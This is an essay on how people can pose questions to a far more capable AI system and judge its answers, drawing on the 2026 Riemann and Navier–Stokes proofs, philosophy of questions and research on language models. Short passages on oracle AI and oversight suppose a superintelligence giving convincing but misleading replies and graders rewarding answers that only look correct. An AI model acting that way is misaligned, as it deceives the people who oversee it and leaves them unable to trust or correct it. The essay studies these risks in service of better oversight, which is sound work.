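# Asking Questions of a Superintelligent System and Understanding Its Answers

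## The problem and the terms it needs

A superintelligent system is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has shown that one exists yet. If one is built, people will want to ask it questions, and they will have to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. Something similar has already happened in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four of his machine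 checks had finished without an error by the following day. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, Alpöge did not yet fully understand the proof himself.

### Asking and comprehending

People need two abilities to learn from a system that is more capable than they are. The first is asking, which means having a question and wording it so that a correct reply tells them what they wanted to know. The second is comprehending, which covers everything after the reply arrives, from judging whether it is right to understanding why. Either ability can fail while the other works.

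Asking about the Riemann Hypothesis went well, but understanding of the answer lagged. Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of the hypothesis long before any AI system existed, and International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) reported that two independent tools had matched the theorem in Alpöge's code to the standard Lean statement. Twelve days after the announcement, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) set out a short derivation that still lacked a proof of one bound it depends on.

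The trouble can also lie in how the question is worded. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven hard problems, has in effect asked whether a fluid that obeys these equations can start out calm and still reach infinite speed. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a solution in September 2026, and Scientific American judged that month that it solved the problem as the institute had written it. But the method depends on an outside force pushing the fluid, which is absent from the problem many experts have in mind. Comprehension was also in doubt, since mathematicians were still trying to work out whether the proof was correct almost a month after its release, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. However, the loophole in the wording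 would exist even if they had all understood the proof completely.

A traveller at a bus stop asks whether the bus from here goes to the airport, and a local says yes. The answer is true and the traveller understands it, but the last bus left an hour ago. Her question was ill-posed because its wording allowed a true answer that didn't tell her what she wanted to know. A question is also ill-posed if it has no answer, usually because it has a false presupposition. A presupposition is something that must be true for a question to have a true answer. For example, "What is the largest prime number?" presupposes that there is one. There are infinitely many primes, so no number is a correct reply, and a system that could reply only with numbers could not give a true answer.

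### Superintelligent systems and oracles

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* reserves the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent in this sense, because it exceeds people in only one field. Its users still outperform it in other fields, and they don't have to worry that it will present its moves in a way meant to flatter them. A system that exceeded people in virtually all fields would also be better than they are at guessing which replies they find convincing, and its users would have no field in which they could detect a false or misleading answer unaided.

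The systems of late 2026 are somewhere in between. In mathematics, they have surpassed experts at finding at least some proofs. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, though in the Riemann case a mathematician still chose the approach. There is less evidence about everyday competence. The newsletter Understanding AI speculated that models able to solve the toughest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

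A superintelligent system could be built as an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Bostrom was the first to suggest the name, according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI safety is a main topic. He returned to the idea in *Superintelligence*. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares the oracle with two other designs: a genie, which tries to bring about whatever its owner wishes, and a sovereign, which acts on its own goals. The paper considers both obviously dangerous and says that an oracle at least appears more benign.

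What people feared from systems that act comes out in an example from Bostrom's book, which Understanding AI recalled after Alpöge's announcement. Someone asks an AI system to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and the system converts the solar system into computing hardware in order to work on it. The request is innocent. All the damage comes from what the system does on the way to the answer, and an oracle, by definition, does nothing to the world on the way. (Building a system that really fits the definition is another matter.)

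The hope is that an oracle can be kept from doing harm because its only action is to reply, and a person can decline to use a reply before it affects the world. The weak step is relying on the person, who may not be able to tell a good reply from a bad one. If people carry out instructions they cannot judge, the oracle is in effect a genie that acts through them.

An oracle's owners can also put good answers to selfish or destructive use, and some answers may be dangerous simply to know. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and that it would remain potentially dangerous. AI companies also build systems other than oracles. Live Science reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from around 10,000 agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, often with tools. The oracle is still useful as a simplified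 case because it involves only a question, a reply and the person who has to deal with that reply.

### Truth, checking and understanding

That person may want to know whether the reply is true, whether she has good reason to believe it, and whether she understands it. Everyday speech doesn't separate these questions, but a simple example from arithmetic shows how they differ. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4². This was true before anybody added the numbers up, and its truth does not depend on who believes it or why.

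Checking an answer means gaining good reason to believe it is correct without having to find it oneself. A suspicious reader could check the rule that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² by adding them up for every *n* up to a thousand. This would give her good reason to believe the rule, but not a proof. She could also follow a proof by algebra. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)², so the rule also holds for *n* + 1. Since it holds for *n* = 1, it holds for every *n*. After following this proof, she may still wonder why the sums are squares.

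Understanding an answer means being able to say why it holds, which parts matter, and what would change if the case were different. A picture can give this understanding of why the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Making a square of *n*² dots one dot wider and one dot taller takes *n* dots along one side, *n* along the other and one in the corner. The total is 2*n* + 1, the next odd number. A reader who sees this knows that the numbers must go up in steps of two because each new border is two dots longer than the one before. She can also say at once what happens if the sum starts at 3 instead of 1. The first dot is missing, so *n* terms come to (*n* + 1)² − 1.

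The judge is whoever must accept or reject an answer, and may be a person or a weaker AI system. How hard an answer is to judge depends a good deal on what comes with it. Suppose the judge asks whether 8,051 is prime and the reply is "no". If the judge checks by dividing by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, the 23rd division will be the first to leave no remainder. If the reply is "no, it is 83 × 97", the judge can check it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer to make the answer quick to check.

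Good reason comes in degrees, and it can mislead. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence in Alpöge's proof at 98 or 99%, Hindustan Times reported, which is very high and still short of certainty. And a judge can have good reason to believe an answer without any understanding of it, or the reverse:

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked** | A diner adds up the restaurant bill line by line and gets the same total. | A tenant has opened the front door with the brass key a thousand times and has no idea why the other keys fail. |
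| **Not checked** | A driver follows a mechanic's account of why the car rattles, but nobody has looked under the car. | A driver on a strange road turns left because the navigation app shows a left turn. |

The driver who has followed the mechanic's explanation may not notice that it could be wrong. Many people believe that winter comes when the Earth is farthest from the Sun. The explanation is easy to follow, identifies the factor that supposedly matters, and even lets people predict what would change if the orbit were a perfect circle. But it is false, because the Earth is nearest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. Strictly, nobody can understand why an answer is true if it is false. People who believe this one only grasp the explanation, which feels the same to them as understanding why an answer is true.

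Mathematicians are now roughly in the position of having a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without understanding it, and they are not used to this. Hindustan Times pointed out that for most of the history of mathematics, only someone who followed the reasoning of a proof could check it, so convincing people also meant explaining the matter to them. The newspaper quoted the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". The Week's round-up of press comment, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, cites The Post for one reason understanding still matters once there is a proof, which is that it allows people to build on the result and connect it with other ideas. One could add that a person who knows which parts of an argument matter also knows where it stops applying, which she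 can't learn just from being told that the proof is correct.

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning, so the same argument can be more legible to one reader than to another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* described Alpöge's 17 million lines as too much for any human to digest but well suited to checking by computer. Ordinary mathematical prose suits human readers better than computers. Formalisation, which means rewriting a statement or proof from such prose into a language like Lean, therefore tends to make an argument easier for a machine to check and harder for a person to read.

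The judge has fewer tools outside mathematics. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, and Hindustan Times predicts that the gap between knowing that something is true and understanding why will be harder to manage there. This is right on the whole, though a clinical trial can show that a drug works long before anyone knows how. Such a trial may take years and thousands of patients, whereas Rubinstein had his result within about a day.

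### Why oversight depends on questions

Oversight is the ability of people to judge what an AI system does and to correct it. Much of it consists of questions and answers. Before a release, developers run evaluations, which are sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. In an audit, outsiders put their own questions to the system and to the company that built it. In training, people or other models often grade the system's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make the kinds of answer with high grades more likely. All of this depends on asking good questions and understanding the answers. An evaluation with a badly worded question measures the wrong thing. A grader who cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct will reward both, and training will then make both more likely. Some methods of oversight don't rely on the system's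 answers, such as reading the record of its actions or examining its internal computations, but someone who finds an odd step in that record will soon want to ask what it was for.

A person who questions a superintelligent system faces several difficulties, in roughly this order. She first needs a concept of the thing she is asking about, and then wording that rules out the answers she does not want. When the answer comes, she has to check it without deriving it herself. In mathematics, a machine can now do much of this checking. In other fields she has to find other ways to check, and to allow for answers that are convincing but false. If the answer is correct, someone still has to put it in a form people can understand. Whether that is always possible is disputed, and those who oversee AI systems will have to decide what to do with answers that remain obscure.

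## Asking about something one has no concept of

Plato described this difficulty about 2,400 years ago in his dialogue *Meno*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, the dialogue opens with the young aristocrat Meno challenging Socrates to say whether virtue can be taught, and turns into an inconclusive search for what virtue is. Socrates admits that he doesn't know what it is and suggests that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, now known as Meno's paradox, in which nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for.

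Fordham University's *Meno’s Paradox* illustrates the second half with the word "chiliagon". A person who has no idea what a chiliagon is cannot tell whether the right answer is a polygon with 1,000 angles or one with 1,001. (It is 1,000.)

The standard reply is that people are rarely so ignorant. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, gives the example of a crossword solver who needs a five-letter word for a visitor, beginning with G. The solver doesn't know the word but has narrowed it down enough to see that "guest" fits when it comes to mind. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) reports an influential reading by the philosophers Gail Fine and Terence Irwin, on which Meno's challenge concerns someone whose mind is blank about the thing. Such a person can't inquire into it because she lacks the description needed to identify it.

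The description can contain very little information. A doctor who has no idea what kind of thing is causing an illness can still refer to it as "whatever is making these patients ill", provided there is only one cause. If she asks a far more capable system, that description may be enough to get a correct answer, because the system does the searching. But it helps her much less in recognising the answer. The crossword solver can check "guest" by counting its letters and comparing its meaning with the clue. If the doctor is told that the cause is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold, her description gives her almost nothing to check this against. Partial knowledge therefore answers Meno's worry about how to look for something unknown better than it answers his worry about how to recognise it.

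### What a question is

Logicians have tried to specify what a person must understand to ask a question. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1958 that knowing a question is the same as knowing what counts as an answer to it. In the approach named after him, a question is the set of its possible answers, so "Is it raining?" is the set containing "It is raining" and "It is not raining". Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel called the simpler kinds of question "elementary questions" in their 1976 logic of questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many writers identify each elementary question with a set or function involving its answers.

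The Dutch philosophers Groenendijk and Stokhof instead treat a question as a division of the possibilities. They group together all the ways the world could be in which the complete true answer is the same. Suppose a host asks which of Ann and Bob came to dinner. A simple set of answers has two members, "Ann came" and "Bob came". The division has four groups: both came, only Ann came, only Bob came, or neither came. With *n* guests there are 2^*n* groups, so ten guests give 1,024.

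The dinner example also shows how a question's possible answers can create a presupposition. If nobody came, neither "Ann came" nor "Bob came" is true, so the two-member set contains no true answer. With that set, the question presupposes that at least one of them came. In general, a question with the possible answers *A*₁, *A*₂, … , *A*ₙ presupposes that at least one of them is true. The four-group version doesn't presuppose that Ann or Bob came, since it includes a group for "neither".

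On either account, someone who cannot think of some of the answers has a problem, but she may still be able to ask the question. "What causes this disease?" covers every cause, including those nobody has a word for yet. A doctor who considers only the causes she can name is asking a narrower question, and she may not notice the difference.

### A cause missing from the list

Suppose the doctor has listed 1,000 possible causes and believes exactly one of them is responsible. She can ask yes/no questions of an oracle that always answers truthfully. She divides the list in two, asks whether the cause is in one half, and keeps the half that the answer doesn't rule out. When the number is odd, she asks about the smaller part. At worst, the number of candidates falls from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Ten questions are enough, because ten yes/no answers can distinguish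 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

Now suppose the true cause isn't on the list. The doctor asks whether it is among the first 500, and the oracle truthfully replies "no". She wrongly concludes that it is among the other 500. After nine more such questions, each truthfully answered "no", she has one candidate left, and it is wrong. Her mistake was assuming that the list contained the cause. She understood every reply, and her arithmetic was correct.

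She can discover this by asking one more question, "Is the last candidate the cause?" She has never asked about that candidate, because it was always in the half she did not name. The oracle says "no", which rules out the only candidate left. If she had begun by asking, "Is the cause on my list?", she would not have needed the other ten questions.

Even without the extra question, ten replies of "no" should make the doctor suspect that her list is incomplete. If the cause were on the list and every candidate were equally likely, only one candidate in 1,000 would produce that run of replies. If she had initially put the chance of an incomplete list at 1%, Bayes' rule would now put it at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%. If she had initially put it at zero, it would still be zero.

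Something like this happened with beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart. In 1886 the Dutch physician Christiaan Eijkman travelled to the East Indies to help find the germ thought to cause it. He later noticed that chickens developed a similar illness on polished white rice and recovered on unpolished rice. He suspected that the rice contained a poison and that something in the bran counteracted it. In 1901 his successor Gerrit Grijns proposed that polished rice lacked a substance the body needs, and in 1912 the biochemist Casimir Funk coined the word "vitamine" for such substances. The germ and poison explanations both assumed that something present was causing the harm. Someone without the concept of a vitamin could still have asked, "Is the cause something these patients lack?", and the answer would have directed them to the possibility they were missing.

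### Bromberger's two predicaments

The MIT philosopher Sylvain Bromberger distinguished two ways of being stuck on a question in his 1960s essays "An Approach to Explanation" and "Why-Questions". *On What We Know We Don't Know* (Bromberger, 1992) collects both essays with later work on the limits of people's ability to conceive and formulate questions and answers.

A person is in a *p-predicament* if she believes that a question has a right answer but has what she considers a decisive objection to every answer she can think of. She is in a *b-predicament* if the question has a right answer that she cannot conceive of. She can usually tell when she is in a p-predicament, because it depends on her own views. A b-predicament depends on what the right answer is, so she may be in one while satisfied with a wrong answer.

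In the 1790s, the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly without hitting obstacles, so they weren't relying on sight. His experiments seemed to rule out touch, smell and taste as well. Then Louis Jurine, a surgeon in Geneva, plugged bats' ears and saw them collide with things, and Spallanzani got the same result. But flying bats appeared to be silent, so there seemed to be nothing for them to hear. Spallanzani had earlier suggested an unknown sixth sense, but that explained little about how the bats avoided obstacles.

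Spallanzani died in 1799 without solving the puzzle. In 1938 Donald Griffin and George Pierce at Harvard detected the bats' cries, which are too high for humans to hear. Hearing had been the right answer, and the objection to it was wrong. Someone in a similar position doesn't need the missing concept to ask about it. She can tell the system what she has ruled out and why, and ask which of her objections is mistaken.

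William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was in a b-predicament when he asked in 1862 what keeps the Sun hot. Burning could have kept it hot for only a few thousand years. He settled on heat from matter falling together under gravity, and concluded that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. The actual figure is about 4.6 billion, and the energy comes from the fusion of hydrogen into helium, which Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920. In 1862 nobody knew that atoms had nuclei or that mass could turn into energy. Kelvin wasn't in a p-predicament, because he had an answer he was content with. Geologists convinced that the Earth was much older than he allowed were in both, since every source of heat they could think of would have run out too soon.

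An example of the b-predicament has to come from the past, or at least from other people. McGinn makes the same point in *Interrogative Closure* about questions people cannot properly formulate, since giving an example would require grasping the formulation. Kit Fine (2018) makes a related argument in *Ignorance of ignorance* that, under quite plausible assumptions, nobody can know that they are ignorant of their own ignorance on a particular point. Roughly, a doctor who knew she was overlooking a particular gap in her knowledge would know about the gap, and so would not be overlooking it.

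She can still know that there are probably gaps somewhere. Kelvin allowed for them when he warned that the Sun could not keep the Earth habitable for many million years more unless there were "sources now unknown to us". Such "unless" clauses are central to Bromberger's theory of why-questions. He proposed that people typically ask "why" when something departs from a general rule, and that the answer completes the rule by stating the exception. A hot body in cold space cools down, *unless* something replaces the heat it loses. Someone who asks "Why is the Sun still hot?" is asking for whatever belongs after "unless". Cross and Roelofsen (2013) treat why-questions separately from elementary questions, and it is often unclear what the possible answers to a why-question are. But a person can ask one without any idea of what belongs after "unless", so a b-predicament need not prevent her from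 asking for an answer she cannot think of.

### Asking without the concept

One remedy is to ask about the presupposition before asking the question. This takes little effort, as the doctor's case shows, and doesn't require the missing concept. Another is to distinguish a question that is merely too hard for the asker from one that has no answer. The essay *Wrong Questions* discusses questions that people can only dissolve, by working out why they seemed to be questions. Its example is the dispute over whether "sound" really means vibrations in the air or the experience of hearing them. According to the essay, a warning sign is that one cannot even imagine a concrete state of the world that would answer the question.

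Being unable to imagine an answer is a reasonable cue that a question is flawed, but the b-predicament produces the same sign. A Victorian geologist couldn't imagine anything that would keep the Sun hot for billions of years, yet his question was sound. A knowledgeable system could tell him which situation he was in if he asked, "Does my question have a right answer?" The weakness of such checks is that the asker has to suspect the right presupposition. A doctor who asks whether the cause of a disease is on her list still assumes that there is only one cause. If the disease needs two causes acting together and both are on the list, a plain "yes" would mislead her.

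A person can also start by asking what she would need to learn to understand the answer. Teaching usually works this way. Kelvin lived until 1907 and saw chemists isolate helium on Earth. A tutor from the future could have told him that four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.7% more than one helium atom, that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, and that the lost mass leaves as energy. He would have known most of those words, but he would have had to give up the principle that chemical elements never change into one another, and accept that mass can become energy. New concepts often come with new claims about the world like these, and the learner has to judge the claims before she is equipped to. The explanation may also use other words she doesn't know. She can ask about those in turn, which works if the explanations eventually reach things she does know and she has time to follow them.

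A chain of small questions requires less of an inquirer at each step. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed this idea in his interrogative model of inquiry, which treats inquiry as a game between an inquirer and a source of answers. At each move, the inquirer may either draw a logical conclusion from what she has already established or put a question to the source, provided that she has established the question's presupposition. Each answer becomes a new premise. One of Hintikka's favourite examples was the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears at night. The questions are whether there was a dog in the stable (yes), whether it barked at the intruder (no), and whom a watchdog does not bark at (someone it knows well). Holmes concludes that the horse's own trainer took it, and Dr Watson, who would never have guessed this, can follow every step.

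Hintikka also showed that, within his model, anything an inquirer can establish by asking questions she can establish by asking yes/no questions alone. Their presuppositions are never a problem, since "it is so or it is not so" is always true. But the result only guarantees that a suitable series of yes/no questions exists. The inquirer still has to choose the questions and put them in a language she has. Kelvin, for example, could not have asked "Do hydrogen nuclei in the Sun fuse into helium?" Hintikka distinguished the rules that define which moves are allowed from the rules of good strategy; a person can know how every chess piece moves and still play badly. Checking presuppositions keeps the inquirer within the rules, but she still needs a strategy for choosing what to ask.

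The *Meno* contains a chain of this kind. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks an enslaved boy how to draw one with twice the area. The boy suggests doubling the side, which gives an area of sixteen, and then tries a side of three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws a line from corner to corner and asks more questions, until the boy agrees that a square built on that line has an area of eight. Socrates only then mentions that experts call the line a diagonal. The boy reached a result he couldn't have stated at the start and learned a new word. But Socrates chose all the questions, and he already knew the answer. A person questioning a superintelligent system has to choose the questions while knowing as little as the boy did.

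She could ask the system, "Given what I want to find out, which question should I ask you?" This may look like the start of a regress, because if she needs help choosing a good question, she may also need help choosing the question that gets her that help, and so on. Thorstad (2022) discusses a similar regress about decisions, in which taking the limits of people's minds into account leads to further decisions about how to decide.

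The regress of questions continues only if each question is as hard to form as the one before. Asking about fusion requires the concept of a nucleus, but asking which question to ask requires only the concepts of a question and a purpose, which she already has. So the regress can stop after one step, provided she can say what she wants to find out, some question exists whose answer would help, and she can use the question the system suggests. If the suggested question contains a word she doesn't know, she can first ask the system to explain the concept. If she can't state her purpose clearly, she has a problem of wording, and repeating the request one level higher won't solve it.

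The philosopher Ned Markosian showed in 1997 how asking for the best question can go wrong. In his story, an angel offers to answer a single question for a gathering of philosophers. They are afraid of wasting it on "What is the best question to ask?", so they ask for a pair consisting of the best question and its answer. The angel replies that the best question is the one they have just asked, and that its answer is the one they are now getting. Theodore Sider objected that the angel's reply can't be right, because a question with such a useless answer is not the best one. The problem also depends on having only one question, since someone allowed two could ask what the best question is and then ask it.

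The more serious objection to letting the system suggest questions is that it then decides what the person asking will find out. Suppose Kelvin, near the end of his life, had asked such a system what to ask about the Sun, and it had suggested, "Do four hydrogen atoms weigh the same as one helium atom?" He would have understood every word and could have asked a chemist to compare the weights, but he might have needed to ask several more questions before he saw what this had to do with sunlight. If the system had suggested a question about gravity instead, he could not have known that it had passed over a better one.

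## Wording a question so that it gets the answer wanted

The traveller at the bus stop got a truthful "yes" about the airport bus an hour after the last one had left. She already had the concepts she needed to ask a better question. If she had asked "Is there another bus to the airport tonight?", the same local would have said no.

People usually get away with careless questions because whoever answers fills in what they left out, as a local does for a traveller asking about a bus. A superintelligent system might do this better than any local, since it would know a great deal about what people in the asker's position tend to want. But it could still guess wrong, and the mistake would be harder to notice. If the local guesses wrong, the traveller finds out when no bus comes, whereas someone who asks the system to design a drug may not discover the mistake for years.

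### Four faults

The simplest fault is an ambiguous term. "How many people live in London?" has at least two correct answers, because fewer than 10,000 people live in the City of London, the old centre, and nearly 9 million live in Greater London. Most people would notice if they got the wrong one, but someone with no idea how large the answer should be would not, and a person questioning a system far more capable than she is will usually be in that position. She can check a term for ambiguity by replacing it with each of its meanings and seeing whether the answer could change. If it couldn't, the ambiguity is harmless. She may know only one of the meanings, so it helps to show the question to somebody from another field, since a statistician and a doctor, for example, understand different things by "significant".

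A missing constraint is harder to find. "Move everybody out" is a correct answer to "How can this district get rid of malaria within a year?" The asker left out that people should be able to stay because it seemed too obvious to mention. To find such gaps, the asker can look for the easiest or most harmful answer that fits the wording, then add a constraint against whatever makes it unacceptable. This only catches the bad answers the asker can think of, and a more capable system can consider many more. New constraints can also introduce ambiguous terms. "Use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy" seems exact, but it doesn't specify whether the limit covers a second machine that the first one switches on.

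Value words such as "best", "safe" and "should" leave the standard of judgement open. In British figures for the 1990s, flying had fewer deaths per kilometre than buses, trains or cars, but more deaths per journey than any of them. So "What is the safest way to travel?" has no single answer until the asker picks a measure. "Should I have this operation?" leaves out even more, because the answer depends on how she weighs a longer life against months of pain. A system that answers "yes" has done that weighing for her. A good test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still give different answers. If they could, she can define the value word, or ask for the facts and do the weighing herself.

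The last fault is asking about a proxy, something that usually goes along with what the asker wants. A hospital manager who wants patients treated sooner asks how to shorten the waiting list, and learns that he can strike off everyone who misses a phone call. He can forbid that, but the next answer may be to make it harder to join the list. Adding constraints works badly because he is asking about the wrong thing. If he can imagine getting exactly what he asked for and being no better off, he has asked about a proxy, and should ask about treatment times instead.

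### The Navier–Stokes problem

Experts can word a question carefully and still get an answer that many of them did not want. The Navier–Stokes equations are Newton's second law applied to each small piece of a fluid:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = *ν*Δ**u** − ∇*p* + **f**

Here **u** is the velocity of the fluid, *p* is the pressure, and *ν* is the viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of friction, pressure and any outside force **f**, such as gravity or stirring. A second equation, div **u** = 0, means the fluid cannot be compressed.

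The Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the Clay Institute's official statement of the problem. In it, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. They differ in what they claim, and in whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats the same pattern in every direction:

| | Fluid fills all of space | Flow repeats in every direction |
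|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever | A | B |
| For some smooth start and some smooth outside force, no flow stays smooth for ever | C | D |
| With no outside force, some smooth start leads to a breakdown | Not listed | Not listed |

The bottom row matters because C is not the denial of A. Let *S*(**u**₀, **f**) be the claim that a fluid with starting velocity **u**₀ and outside force **f** has a smooth flow that lasts for ever. Statement A is that *S*(**u**₀, 0) is true for every **u**₀. Its denial is that *S*(**u**₀, 0) is false for at least one **u**₀, while C is only that *S*(**u**₀, **f**) is false for at least one pair of **u**₀ and **f**. Zero counts as a smooth force, so the denial of A would prove C. But C doesn't prove the denial of A, because A and C could both be true. One mathematician could win the prize for showing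 that a smooth flow can break down, and another could later show that this never happens without an outside force.

The wording is otherwise very careful. Fefferman wants only "physically reasonable" flows, and he defines that value term. In A and C, it means that the flow's velocity and pressure are smooth and its total energy stays below some fixed limit. He also requires the force to be smooth, without which C would be trivial. Smooth velocity and pressure cannot balance a force that switches on abruptly, so any such force would leave the equations with no smooth solution, even though the fluid's speed stayed finite everywhere.

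The original problem statement omitted the requirement, later added in the errata, that in the repeating case the pressure must repeat as well as the velocity. Without it, the whole fluid could move in one direction at speed *t*/(1 − *t*), starting at rest and reaching infinite speed at time 1. The velocity repeats because it is the same everywhere. No outside force acts on the fluid, which is pushed by a pressure that falls steadily and without end in the direction of motion. This is plainly not what anyone meant by a fluid breaking down. It would not have won the prize, though, because D requires that there be no smooth solution at all, and still water also satisfies the equations here.

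The main result of OpenAI's September 2026 proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is that for every viscosity, some smooth outside force makes a fluid at rest reach infinite speed in a finite time while its energy stays bounded. If the proof is correct, it establishes C, and a corollary establishes D. Without the force, the fluid in this example would stay at rest.

The proof is still more than a trick. As OpenAI points out, anyone can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and define the force as whatever balances the equation. The difficulty is that such a force usually becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's construction, fluid spirals inwards in a vortex whose core shrinks towards a point, faster in width than in height. Added ripples cancel the parts of the force that would otherwise become infinite, and the remaining force is smooth even at the moment of breakdown.

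Still, many mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid can break down on its own. *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, gives this as the reason they disputed the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Fefferman making a similar point about walls. He said a breakdown in a container might be due to the container, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning applies to an outside force. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) wrote in early September that mathematicians widely expected a breakdown to be possible with a smooth force, and that it should be possible even without one.

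Fefferman, who wrote the problem statement, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled". He had deliberately offered four routes to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the force a "controversial loophole". That term is a little unfair, since the problem openly included the force, but the leeway did allow the prize question to be answered while the more interesting one stayed open. The difference may have seemed unimportant in 2000. The mathematician Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa underlies the 2026 results, told Quanta Magazine that even ten years ago nobody believed these equations broke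 down at all.

The question also changed as people repeated it. Smithsonian Magazine described it as a yes-or-no question about whether the equations always give smooth solutions, which leaves out the force. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* included the force but wrongly said the prize was for the version without it. OpenAI's abstract doesn't mention the force, although the theorem on the same page does.

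On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* called this a stronger result than OpenAI's. In all of space, it is stronger in the exact sense above, because it would prove C and refute A. But Hindustan Times reported that the pair had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

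Some mathematicians see even the question without a force as a proxy for developing understanding. Tao calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal". In a post quoted in The Standard's *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, he later wrote that AI had solved the problem "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained". The proxy was a good one for most of the problem's history, because nobody expected to solve the problem without learning a lot on the way.

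### What language models do with vague requests

When a request leaves something out, a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) can ask about it, guess without saying so, or answer and state how it read the request. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that models often guess and rarely ask. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of conversations between people with logs of people talking to AI assistants, and found that the assistants asked for clarification about a third as often as people did.

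Models often guess correctly what a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models met requirements that had been left out of their prompts, and they met 41.1% of them. However, prompts with gaps were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or another part of the prompt changed. A question that works only because the model guessed correctly may therefore stop working after the next update, even if its wording stays the same.

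A model's wrong guesses about missing details can be hard to correct later. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. The models did almost as well as with the original instructions when they got all the pieces in a single message, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over several messages. The models tended to commit to a solution early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep those assumptions after the missing details arrived.

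Models handle vague requests much better when they ask for the missing details. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from reports of real software bugs and let some models question a simulated user who knew them. Being able to ask improved performance by up to 74% compared with working from the vague report alone. But the models were poor at telling which reports were vague.

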